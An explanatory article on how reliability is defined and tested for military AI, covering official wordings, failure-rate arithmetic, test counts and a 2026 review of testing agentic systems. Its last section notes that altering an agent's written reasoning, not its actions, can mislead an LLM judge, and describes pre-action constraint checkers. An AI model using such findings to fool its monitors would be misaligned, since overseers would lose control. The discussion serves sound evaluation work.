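# The reliability of AI systems in military use

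## What reliability means for a military system that contains AI

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its required function, for a stated time, under stated conditions. Engineers apply the idea to radios, engines and missiles, and armed forces care about it because a vehicle that stops halfway through a mission can leave its crew worse off than having no vehicle at all. More and more military systems now contain artificial intelligence (AI), which here means software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Such software can run normally on working hardware and still produce a wrong answer. The definition of reliability still applies to these systems, but each of its terms is harder to specify.

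Military AI includes very different systems. The Pentagon counted 378 uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a review published that October by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress. One of its examples is Maven, an image-recognition project dating from 2017 that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. Targeting support goes further by helping commanders decide what to strike. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

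Language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, reached most of the American forces through GenAI.mil, a service that has offered commercial chatbots to personnel since December 2025. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the service had 1.5 million users by June 2026, up from 80,000 in its first month, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. The same models drive agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, and the Pentagon is building a network of agents for its commanders. Most autonomous vehicles and weapons are not yet in use in large numbers. The US Army wants to speed up the fielding (the release to forces for operational use) of autonomous combat vehicles, supply boats, breaching systems and "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to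 Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

### The four parts of the definition

The required function has to be defined first, because a failure is any departure from it. A fault is a defect in a program that causes a failure when certain conditions arise. *Reliability*, a reference entry on AI by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed, Escobar and colleagues, draws this distinction and adds that AI often lacks a clear specification, so many of its failures come from neither a bug nor broken hardware. Models are trained to recognize missile carriers, for example, largely because nobody can specify in terms of pixels what one looks like.

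In a 2022 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Emelia Probasco imagines software that recognises mobile missile carriers in imagery but sometimes mistakes one for a passenger bus. That error lets a weapon escape, whereas mistaking a bus for a missile carrier may kill the passengers. A requirement that gives only a "percentage correct" does not distinguish between these errors, so it leaves out most of what a commander would want to know.

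Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. Developers design and test a system for a certain range of places, weather, targets and durations, called its operating envelope. How often each situation occurs within that envelope, which engineers call the operational profile, matters too. Suppose a recogniser finds 98% of missile carriers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. Near a missile base, where one vehicle in ten is a carrier, 100,000 vehicles produce 9,800 correct alerts and 900 false ones, so about 92% of alerts are right. In a city where one vehicle in a thousand is a carrier, the same number of vehicles produces 98 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so only 9% are right. An analyst who had learned to trust the software at the base would be badly misled by the same software in the city.

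Time is simple to specify for a truck, but for AI someone has to choose the unit. Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues list calendar time, cycles, calls to an algorithm, miles driven and the length of a conversation with a chatbot. Flight hours suit a drone, but the number of images makes more sense for an image recogniser, because it has no chance to fail while idle.

Probability ties the other parts together. Let R(t) be the probability that a system runs without failure up to time t, and let the hazard rate z(t) be the rate at which systems that have survived to time t then fail. The two stand in the relation R(t) = exp(−∫z(x)dx), with the integral running from 0 to t. If the hazard rate is constant it equals 1/MTBF, where MTBF is the mean time between failures, and the expression reduces to

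R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

For a system with an MTBF of 500 hours on a 24-hour mission, R = exp(−24/500) = exp(−0.048), or about 0.953. Roughly one mission in 21 will include a failure. The MTBF is an average, and the chance of reaching 500 hours without a failure is only exp(−1), about 37%. If twenty such vehicles set out and fail independently, the chance that all twenty complete the mission without a failure is only 38%. To raise a single vehicle's reliability from 0.953 to 0.99, its builders would need an MTBF of nearly 2,400 hours, and demonstrating that would take far more than 2,400 hours of testing.

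A constant hazard rate is a strong assumption. It implies that a system that has already run for 400 hours is as likely to survive the next 24 as a new one, and that conditions around it do not worsen. If an enemy begins jamming twelve hours into the mission and cuts the MTBF from 500 hours to 50 for the remainder, R falls to exp(−(12/500 + 12/50)), about 0.77, which could not have been predicted from the average over past missions.

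### Time, for software that does not wear out

A trained model can become less reliable over time because the things around it change, even though the model itself doesn't wear out like a bearing or a battery. Given the same file, input and settings, it will compute in ten years what it computes today.

A military AI system's surroundings change as armies buy new vehicles and repaint old ones, and as the seasons alter how a landscape looks from above. Probasco gives the example of software that works well on one region's woodland camouflage and then moves to a region with different patterns. The data can also change when the surroundings don't, as when a unit replaces a camera or a supplier reformats a feed. Specialists use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, and they call the shift drift when it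 builds up gradually. Pokorni (2025), in *Reliability of artificial intelligence in civilian and military applications*, treats AI reliability as a combination of hardware, software, data and people, and counts scarce test data and training on unrealistic data among the causes of unreliability. Both make drift worse, since a model that has learned from a small or artificial sample is more likely to fail when conditions change.

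The software version changes too. A vendor's update may improve a model on average but make it worse for one kind of target, so test results apply only to the version tested. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which has set US policy since 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system on which forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule was meant to give the government control over suppliers, but it also helps ensure that the system in the field matches the one tested. If a force freezes its version, the test results still apply to that version, but the model may become less suited to the conditions it faces as they change. Updating the model will often require new tests.

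Small declines in accuracy can have large effects over many uses. In Probasco's example, the share of missile carriers the recogniser identifies falls from 99.99% to 98%. If errors are independent, the chance of identifying all of 100 carriers drops from 99% to 13%. She takes reliability to mean that the error rate stays constant over the period of use, which is narrower than the classical definition. A recogniser that was right 60% of the time every year would meet her definition, but under a requirement to identify every carrier it would fail four times in ten from its first day.

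### War as an operating condition

In war, a system's environment includes an opponent who studies the system. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a training card that Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to produce, borrows Clausewitz's term "friction" for the small mishaps (bad weather, garbled messages, broken equipment) that disrupt every plan, and adds the adversary's efforts to confuse, spoof and misdirect.

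Friction makes conditions harsher and more varied, but testers can imitate at least some of it with dust, darkness and poor radio links. Deception undermines the idea of a fixed operational profile. If a recogniser fails on one image in 10,000 in tests, that rate describes the images the testers chose. An opponent who discovers which image causes the failure will supply that one. The probability of failure then depends on how much the opponent knows and how easily he can reproduce the weakness, neither of which can be determined by counting past images.

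In a webinar outline, CSIAC, a US military information centre for cybersecurity and information systems, defines reliability in the usual military sense, as completing a specific mission without failure. It explains that engineers generally understand how traditional hardware and software fail and can address these failures early in design. AI adds failures that they understand less well, caused by weak models, the supply of data, hostile manipulation and the way people and machines work together. All four kinds can occur at once on a contested battlefield.

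### Accuracy, availability and other neighbours

People use "reliability" interchangeably with the names of several related properties, including accuracy and availability. Accuracy is how close outputs come to the true values, usually measured as the share of correct answers on a particular set of examples. It doesn't measure performance over time or on any other set. Availability is the share of time in which a system is ready for use. If a system has a mean time between failures of 500 hours and repairs take 10 hours on average, its availability is 500/510, or 98%, but its probability of completing a 24-hour mission without a failure is 95.3%. The gap between availability and reliability can be very large for a chatbot, because its server may answer every request for a year while many of the answers are false.

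Robustness is how well a system performs when circumstances vary, and the White House definition includes circumstances outside the intended operating conditions. Reliability applies only within the stated conditions, so a system can be highly reliable in a narrow set of conditions and fail just outside them. Safety is about harm. A drone that lands whenever its software registers uncertainty may be very safe but almost useless, while a bomb that always explodes on schedule is reliable regardless of what it hits. Security is protection against people who want to break in, steal data or corrupt the system. It affects reliability because a compromised system may stop doing its job, but different specialists handle it, using different tests. Probasco objects to loose official language because engineers have to verify such properties one at a time and cannot verify a single term that covers several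 of them.

### The official wordings in late 2026

The most exact official definition of reliability comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their 2022 vocabulary defines it as the ability of an item to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval ...". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this definition in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations of all kinds.

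The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, took a different approach in 2020. Its "Reliable" principle requires AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses", and requires testing and assurance of their safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout the life cycle. The principle gives officials instructions but doesn't specify what engineers should measure, and Probasco objected that it merges separate properties and omits consistent performance over time. The *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the 2019 proposal on which the principle was based, was somewhat closer to engineering practice. It came from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, and has "domain of use" where the adopted text has "uses", and "robustness" where the adopted text has "effectiveness". A domain of use resembles an operating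 envelope, which would cover conditions such as terrain and weather that a description of a use can leave out.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy follows the American sentence closely, keeping the word "robustness" but changing "uses" to "use cases". A non-binding international declaration on military AI, which the Pentagon promoted in 2023, also calls for "explicit and well-defined uses" and for testing across the life cycle, according to a Pentagon article on the website of the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing.

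Britain's Ministry of Defence requires its systems to be "suitably reliable". They must meet their design and deployment criteria and perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters", which the ministry must review regularly, especially when a system learns or moves to a new context. *Measuring Reliability*, a companion training card, says that project teams should set thresholds within the system's operational design domain (a British and automotive term for, roughly, the operating envelope). Combat may require a much higher threshold than training. Where AI replaces people or established methods, it must be at least as reliable as they were. This last rule is the most useful of the three but the hardest to apply, because someone must have measured the people's reliability on the same task in comparable conditions.

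The newest definition of reliability, in the White House memorandum of June 2026, is the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is the ISO definition without the time interval. Probasco had criticized the 2020 principle for a similar omission, because it overlooked consistent performance over time. The memorandum also defines robustness and controllability separately, with controllability meaning the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Probasco had urged the Pentagon in 2022 to separate such terms.

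| Wording | Function | Conditions | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, also NIST | "as required" | "given conditions" | "given time interval" | none |
| Department of Defense, 2020 | "explicit, well-defined uses" | only as part of the use | life cycle, for testing | none |
| NATO, 2021 | "use cases" | only as part of the use case | life cycle, for testing | none |
| UK Ministry of Defence | design and deployment criteria | review in new contexts | regular review | "acceptable" parameters, no figure |
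| White House, 2026 | "as required" | "given conditions" | none | none |

None of them gives a figure for reliability. That is defensible, because a figure that suits a supply planner would be absurd for a missile, but each programme must then choose its own figure or work without one.

All of these texts are still in effect in late October 2026, but some have more force than others. The presidential memorandum binds US agencies. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that it also ordered a revision of the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2020 principles remained on its website in August, and GAO still describes the department's "Responsible AI" approach as the way it implements them. The guidance for applying them is weaker. In KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*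 (2026), Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that the 2021 memo with the department's tenets for responsible AI is "not a department instruction". The leadership's priorities have also changed. In a January speech reported by the War Department, Secretary Pete Hegseth put speed first and said the department would now treat "barriers" in certain areas as operational risks, including in test and evaluation (gathering and judging evidence on how a system performs). He may have meant obstacles to testing or testing itself as an obstacle, and the difference is considerable for a principle that consists mainly of a duty to test.

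Britain's Ministry of Defence (MOD) still uses the 2022 principles as its reference, and a policy document, JSP 936, *Dependable AI*, puts them into effect. The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork Responsible AI Senior Officers Report 2025* (2025) cites both.

### Systems without a defined function

Every one of these wordings assumes that somebody has decided what the system is for. Somebody has decided this for a system that recognises missile carriers, but not for a general-purpose chatbot. A chatbot can summarise a manual, translate an intercepted message, write code or suggest a course of action, and its makers cannot list in advance what soldiers will type. Its reliability is undefined, even in principle, until someone specifies a use and says which outputs would be failures.

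Michael described loading a set of papers into the Pentagon's chatbot and having it draft an annual report to Congress in five hours, a task that would have taken staff 200 hours. If such a draft contained 200 factual statements, each with an independent 99.5% chance of being correct, it would be free of false statements about 37% of the time. That is the chatbot's success rate if the required function is a report that can go to Congress as it stands. If the required function is a first draft for staff to check line by line, with at least 95% of the statements correct, the chatbot would succeed almost always. The model, prompt and output are the same in both cases. A public benchmark score does not help to choose between these figures, because it measures success on the benchmark's own tasks, in the proportions its designers chose.

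One reply is that reliability should be assessed for each use and never for the model itself. A department could in principle define and test each "use case", GAO's term for a specific scenario in which someone employs AI, but this would be difficult in practice. The Pentagon has counted a few hundred use cases, but it has given chatbots to well over a million people, who invent new uses every working day. The White House memorandum also orders that the most advanced models be made "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". It is hard to see how a tool provided on those terms can have "explicit, well-defined uses" unless the department restricts what people may do with it. Otherwise, the department would have to accept that most uses will have no reliability figure.

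Agents make the gap wider because they act on their own intermediate results, whereas a chatbot's user reads each answer before acting on it. The required function of an agent therefore has to cover its steps as well as its end product, including which files it may open, which orders it may send, and when it must stop.

### Failures that give no sign

When an engine stops, a screen goes dark or a data link drops, the operator knows at once and can switch to another method. Other failures are silent, meaning that the operator gets no sign when they happen.

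AI is prone to silent failure because of how it produces its outputs. A typical image classifier divides a total score of 1 among the categories in its training data. If the camera picks up an unfamiliar type of vehicle, the classifier still divides the whole score among those categories, and the display shows the highest-scoring one just as it would show a correct label. A language model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, and just as fluently. Specialists call these false sentences hallucinations or, less often, confabulations. Nothing breaks in either case, so an ordinary fault alarm has nothing to detect.

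Older equipment can also fail silently, as when a misaligned gunsight gives a steady, plausible, but wrong aim. But a crew can check the sight against a known target before setting out, and that check holds for every shot until something knocks the sight out of alignment. An image-recognition system that passes on a hundred known images may fail on the next one simply because that image is different.

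Finding a silent failure requires ground truth, the established facts used to check an output. In a factory or a hospital, those facts usually become known eventually. In war, they may come weeks after a strike, from investigators at the site, or never. For example, if software labels a missile carrier as a bus and the carrier drives away, no one may ever learn of the error.

This distorts the reliability figures, because an MTBF calculated from operating logs counts only the failures that somebody noticed. If operators of the earlier system, with a true MTBF of 500 hours, notice one failure in five, the MTBF calculated from their logs will be 2,500 hours, and the calculated reliability for a 24-hour mission will be 0.990 instead of 0.953. A programme office that requires 0.98 would pass the system on that record, although its true reliability is below the requirement.

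## How much testing a reliability claim needs

A programme office that requires a reliability of 0.98 has to decide how many tests would justify believing that a system meets it. The simplest case, and the best possible result, is a test with no failures. Suppose each trial ends in success or failure, the trials are independent, and the probability of success is always R. The probability of n successes in a row is then Rⁿ. A system with R = 0.90 has a 35% chance of completing ten trials without a failure, so ten successes in a row are weak evidence that a system's reliability is higher than 0.90. The chance that a system with R = 0.90 completes 29 trials without a failure is less than 5%.

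### The zero-failure rule

Testers turn this into a rule by choosing a confidence level C, commonly 95%. They then pick n large enough that a system with reliability R, or anything worse, would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C. That means Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

rounded up to a whole number. The office that requires 0.98 needs 149 trials without a failure. Other claims need the following numbers:

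| Reliability claimed | 80% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number of trials needed by only about half, but each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies it by ten. At 95% confidence, the number needed is always close to 3 divided by the failure probability that the office is willing to accept.

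The 95% confidence level means that a system with a reliability below 0.99 would complete 299 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The probability that a system which passed the test is better than 0.99 also depends on how likely it was to be that good beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Good systems can also fail under this rule. A system with a true reliability of 0.999, a tenth of the permitted failure rate, will have at least one failure in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. Testers can allow for this by accepting one failure, but then they need 473 trials to support the same claim of 0.99. They can't run 299 trials, see one failure, explain it away and keep the original claim.

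For a system that operates continuously, hours replace trials. Setting the earlier formula for a constant hazard rate, exp(−T/MTBF), equal to 1 − C gives

T = MTBF × ln(1/(1 − C))

Demonstrating a claimed mean time between failures (MTBF) at 95% confidence takes about three times that many hours of testing without a failure (the exact factor is −ln 0.05, or 2.996). An MTBF of 500 hours therefore takes 1,498 hours of testing. For a vehicle to have a reliability of 0.99 on a 24-hour mission, its MTBF must be nearly 2,400 hours, which takes about 7,150 hours to demonstrate. That is 298 days of continuous running for one vehicle, or about a month for ten. Splitting the hours among ten vehicles is valid only if the hazard rate is constant. Ten vehicles tested only in July would accumulate enough hours, but the test would not cover winter conditions.

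Someone also has to decide what counts as a trial. To support a claim about how often software misses missile carriers, each of the 299 trials must include a carrier. In a city where one vehicle in a thousand is a carrier, about 299,000 vehicles would have to pass before ordinary traffic supplied that many. Testers therefore stage the carriers or collect old images of them, and either choice makes the test less like the conditions of use. A claim about false alarms needs a separate set of trials with other vehicles, such as buses and lorries.

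### A separate claim for each environment

Overall reliability is an average over the operational profile. If a system spends a share w₁ of its missions in one environment, w₂ in the next and so on, then

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …

Suppose a system is used equally often in ten environments, never fails in nine of them and succeeds 90% of the time in the tenth. A tester could honestly report its overall reliability as 0.99, but a force that goes to war in the tenth environment would see one mission in ten fail.

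Spreading 299 trials over the ten environments puts about 30 in each, which is enough to support a claim of only 0.90 there. Claiming 0.99 separately for every environment takes 299 trials in each, or 2,990 in all. Each claim still has its own 5% risk of error, so the risk that at least one of the ten is wrong is higher. If the office wants 95% confidence in all ten claims together, it can test each at 99.5% confidence, which takes 528 trials per environment, or 5,280 in all.

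Ten environments is a small number. Four kinds of weather, three levels of light, five terrains and three degrees of jamming make 180 combinations, and 299 trials in each would come to 53,820. No one tests a vehicle or a missile that many times, so testers assume that results carry over between neighbouring conditions. For example, they assume that a system which works in light rain and heavy rain also works in moderate rain. This assumption is usually reasonable for an engine but is a guess for a learned model, and the tester should state it as part of the claim. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that claims should be explicit because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

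Conventional software had the same difficulty long before machine learning became common. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. At the time, nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, because nobody could measure how much "stress" an environment puts on software. An engineer can measure how much rougher one road is than another, but there is no obvious way to measure how much two cities differ for an image recogniser.

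### Claims that testing cannot reach

At high enough reliability, the rule requires more testing than anyone could complete. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, works through such a case. It uses the same model as above, in which software is a black box that receives a stream of inputs and has a small, constant probability of failing on each. The required failure probability is one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. One copy on test would run for 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running side by side would take 114 years.

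Butler and Finelli also examined an obvious way to reduce the testing needed, in which separate teams write three versions of the program and the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But they cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Models trained on the same imagery seem at least as likely to fail on the same inputs.

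Most military AI doesn't face a requirement of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology needed for protection from the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed for protection from a system's own faults. The 1993 papers don't show that testing is impossible for claims between 0.99 and 0.9999. Whether it is practical depends on the cost of each trial. A laboratory can run 2,995 images through a recogniser in minutes, but 2,995 missile launches would be too expensive for any budget.

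Butler and Finelli make one exception to their conclusion, for systems that receive inputs slowly and that testers can run much faster than real time. Such systems, which include a good deal of military software, may be testable even to very high levels of reliability. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting their requirement would take 1.3 years. A planning aid or a tool that reviews reports might qualify. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody must check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If an analyst needs an hour to check one proposed target, 2,995 checks will take about a year and a half of full-time work.

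The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock concluded that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a figure also given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (2.996 divided by the human rate). Paddock said in an Automotive Fleet report that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles by then, and she thought that even ten million would be too few to support statistical conclusions.

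Showing that a car is *better* than a human driver takes far more driving, because the tester has to tell two similar rates apart. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND estimated five billion miles for a 20% improvement. The paper criticizes RAND and others for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a different criterion for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. This criticism applies to the estimates for showing improvement but not to the figure of 275 million miles, because the zero-failure rule doesn't use the normal approximation.

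Cars have a large advantage over weapons here because they keep driving in real conditions after release, and crashes get reported. A weapon may spend years in storage and then face its real operating conditions all at once.

### What other evidence can save

The usual reply is that testers already know who built a system, how earlier versions performed and what happened in simulation, and that ignoring this evidence would be wasteful.

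Bayesian statistics is the formal way to use such knowledge. Before the test, the tester assigns a probability to each possible level of reliability, called a prior, and then updates it with the results. Suppose experts are 90% sure that a system has a reliability of 0.999 but think there is a 10% chance that it is only 0.95. After 50 trials without a failure, far fewer than 2,995, the probability that the reliability is only 0.95 falls from 10% to 0.9%.

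The reduction in testing comes almost entirely from the prior, though. If the bad system's reliability is 0.99 instead of 0.95, the same 50 trials leave a 6.6% chance of having the bad system, because a system that fails once in a hundred trials will often survive 50. The experts would have to know how bad their system could be if they were wrong about it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that such claims are hardly ever certain and that expert judgement will still play a part in them. If an expert is 90% sure that a system fails less than once in a thousand uses, and nothing limits how badly it might perform otherwise, the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as 10%.

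Littlewood and Strigini asked what a tester may conclude without any prior knowledge. They represented ignorance by a particular flat prior, and found that after t₀ hours without a failure the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a system with 1,500 failure-free hours has a 98.4% chance of completing a 24-hour mission. The zero-failure rule gives 95.3% for the same record, but that is a lower limit at 95% confidence, whereas 98.4% is a best estimate. A requirement should specify which of the two it means. A tester who wants an even chance of a million hours without a failure, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system is that reliable.

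A contractor's reputation is also a prior, but a weak one. If all n of its earlier products met their requirements, and each new product can be treated as a random draw from the same process, the probability that the next one will meet its requirements is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes out of five, that probability is 86%. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this was probably optimistic, because a new product is rarely similar enough to the old ones.

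Reliability growth models instead use evidence from debugging. Engineers run a program until it fails, fix the cause and run it again, and the model extrapolates from the lengthening gaps between failures. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, argued that such predictions can increase trust in software such as the Space Shuttle's flight programs when engineers combine them with safety criteria, risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing. The models work best at moderate levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, while total test time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364. Reliability grew more slowly than testing because the faults that cause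 frequent failures show up early, and those that rarely cause failures remain. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from another program and estimated that finding the last bug before the program met their requirement would take 340,000 years.

Growth models assume that fixes work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can add a new fault, and that in some large programs repairs eventually become as likely to do harm as good. With learned models, it isn't clear what a fix is. Engineers can't delete the fault that makes a recogniser confuse a carrier with a bus, so they add examples, retrain, and find out what else has changed. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) report in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* that researchers have nevertheless fitted growth models to AI, including to records of when driverless cars in California disengaged from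 automatic control. They also say this is difficult because the environment affects a learned model much more than it affects ordinary software, and because some of the model's errors may never go away however long debugging lasts.

Simulation is a third way to reduce field testing, and in theory it allows the largest reduction. A simulator can run a million missions over a weekend and include situations that would be too dangerous or too rare to stage. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, says that simulation is the only way to get data on scenarios that have not yet occurred. But a million runs without a failure justify great confidence only in how the system performs in the simulator. They are weak evidence of how it will perform in the real world until someone has compared the simulator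 with real conditions. That comparison requires field trials, and for a learned model it has to cover the details that affect the model, such as sensor noise or the texture of a camouflage net, which may not look important to a person. Simulation is probably most useful for finding failures, because a failure in simulation is worth investigating even if the simulator is crude.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. British guidance for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini quote from a 1991 draft, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed higher reliability had to get it from separate safety equipment.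 The rule is attractive for weapons too, because it keeps the reliability claim modest enough to test.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The number 299 depends on four assumptions: the trials are independent, the mix of test cases matches the mix in use, the system stays the same, and testers recognise every failure. All four are harder to satisfy with learned models.

Independence is the easiest assumption to violate without noticing. Suppose 299 test images come from 13 flights, with 23 images from each. Images from one flight share the light, the camera and often the vehicle, so a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. If the correlation within a flight is 0.5, the standard correction for clustered samples divides the count by 1 + 22 × 0.5 = 12, which leaves the equivalent of about 25 independent trials. That is slightly too few to support a reliability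 of 0.90, although the test seemed to support 0.99. In the extreme case, rerunning a fixed model on an identical image adds no evidence.

The right mix of test conditions is harder to choose for war than for almost any other activity. The National Academies say that performance figures are meaningful for operations only if the data represent the conditions of deployment, and that covering all the possible inputs is much harder than making sure each example is valid. Testers can reweight the results from each environment if they know the operational profile, meaning how often the system will face each one, but nobody knows this before a war, and the enemy will try to change it. A mismatch between test and wartime conditions is also a bigger problem for a learned model, because its accuracy outside the data it has seen can't be worked out from its design and has to be measured.

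Vendors and armed forces retrain models in order to change them, so evidence from earlier tests may no longer hold. When a programmer repairs a conventional program, engineers can often trace which functions use the altered lines and keep their evidence about the others. Retraining can alter every number in a model at once, so the old evidence is not certain to hold for any part of it. That evidence still has some value, because a model that has learned from slightly more data usually behaves much like its predecessor, but this expectation is another prior that needs support. The National Academies treat a retrained model as a newer version that needs its own evaluation, for as long as the model is in use. They find systems that learn continuously especially troublesome because these systems keep changing while they are being tested.

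Taken literally, this means that a model with a claimed reliability of 0.999 and monthly updates needs 2,995 fresh trials a month, or nearly 36,000 a year. Rerunning the old images takes much less work and is a good way to catch a version that has got worse. But the results gradually stop being independent evidence. Each time developers use the same images to choose between versions, they favour versions that happen to do well on them, and the score overstates the model's reliability a little more.

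The last assumption, that testers recognise failures, matters most for the silent failures that AI is prone to. If testers notice only one failure in five, 299 apparently clean trials support a reliability of about 0.95. To correct for this, testers divide the permitted failure rate by the share of failures they notice, but they need to know that share. It may be close to one on a test range where staff placed every target. For a language model's summary of 400 intercepted messages, it could be almost anything unless somebody reads the messages.

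### Agents, and a review of 240 test practices

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) found in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a review published in August, that agents strain these assumptions more severely. When the Pentagon launched its network of agents for commanders in June, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". The researchers examined whether known methods could fulfil such a promise. They extracted 240 distinct test practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies. They then worked out what each practice presupposes about the system being tested, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions in four clusters, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

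| Cluster | What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Behaviour falls into classes that a sample can represent; inputs are known in advance; tools and connections are fixed | It makes up its own sequence of actions, chooses its sources and may gain tools after testing |
| Stability | Repeated runs are independent; evidence holds until a declared change; the objective stays fixed | Each step builds on the last, memory accumulates and priorities shift |
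| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass one another free text that no one specified |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to step in | It works fast, changes with use and delegates tasks |

Testing a sample from each class of behaviour can miss a dangerous case. In one invented scenario, an agent that allocates forces proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts behaviour into classes will class both as reassignments of units and test only one. If the tester picks the first, the test won't show that the second would leave the main force exposed.

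In another scenario, an agent maintains a picture of the sea around a group of ships and hands it over from one watch to the next. It passes on its own earlier inferences along with the observations, without marking which are which. Its behaviour now depends on what it has stored, but the software version has not changed since the test and nothing triggers a retest. The zero-failure rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. Neither is true any longer, but the records do not show this.

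Richard and colleagues use the engineering idea of an assurance case, which consists of claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that connects the two. They locate the problem in the argument. A well-run test can give a true result that still doesn't justify a conclusion about the agent in the field, so more trials of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem.

The paper concludes that the documented practices support no broad claim about a whole system. It therefore derives ten narrower claims that testers might try to support: three about specifiability, three about stability and four about agents working in combination. Some narrower claims could still be supported if the methods mature. One is that an agent can be trusted in a bounded role, such as giving advice on supply in a stated kind of operation. This idea comes from driverless cars, and the paper admits that it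 transfers imperfectly, because weather and road types are easier to list than the conditions of a contested battlefield.

Testers can also judge an agent's whole path, including which tools it chose and the order of its actions, and so catch a dangerous plan even when the final answer is acceptable. Doing this at scale probably requires a second model as the judge. The review cites work in which altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judge's false positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues conclude that such judges are better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. That seems right, because the judge is also a learned model whose reliability is unknown.

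The best-supported claim concerns executable constraints, which are formal rules that a separate checker applies to each consequential action before the agent can carry it out. One such rule might require prior authorisation for certain kinds of order. Engineers can state a rule like this precisely even when they can't specify the mission. For some versions, they claim only that the agent will comply with at least a stated probability. Supporting a claim of 0.999 then takes 2,995 independent runs without a violation, as in the table at the start.

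Testers may also be able to measure how much an agent's results vary between identical runs, which they need to know to tell an improvement from noise. The review cites an analysis in which the reported effects of seven out of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the designs' own variation between runs. Some of the remaining evidence could come only from monitoring after fielding, with conditions under which the earlier results no longer count.

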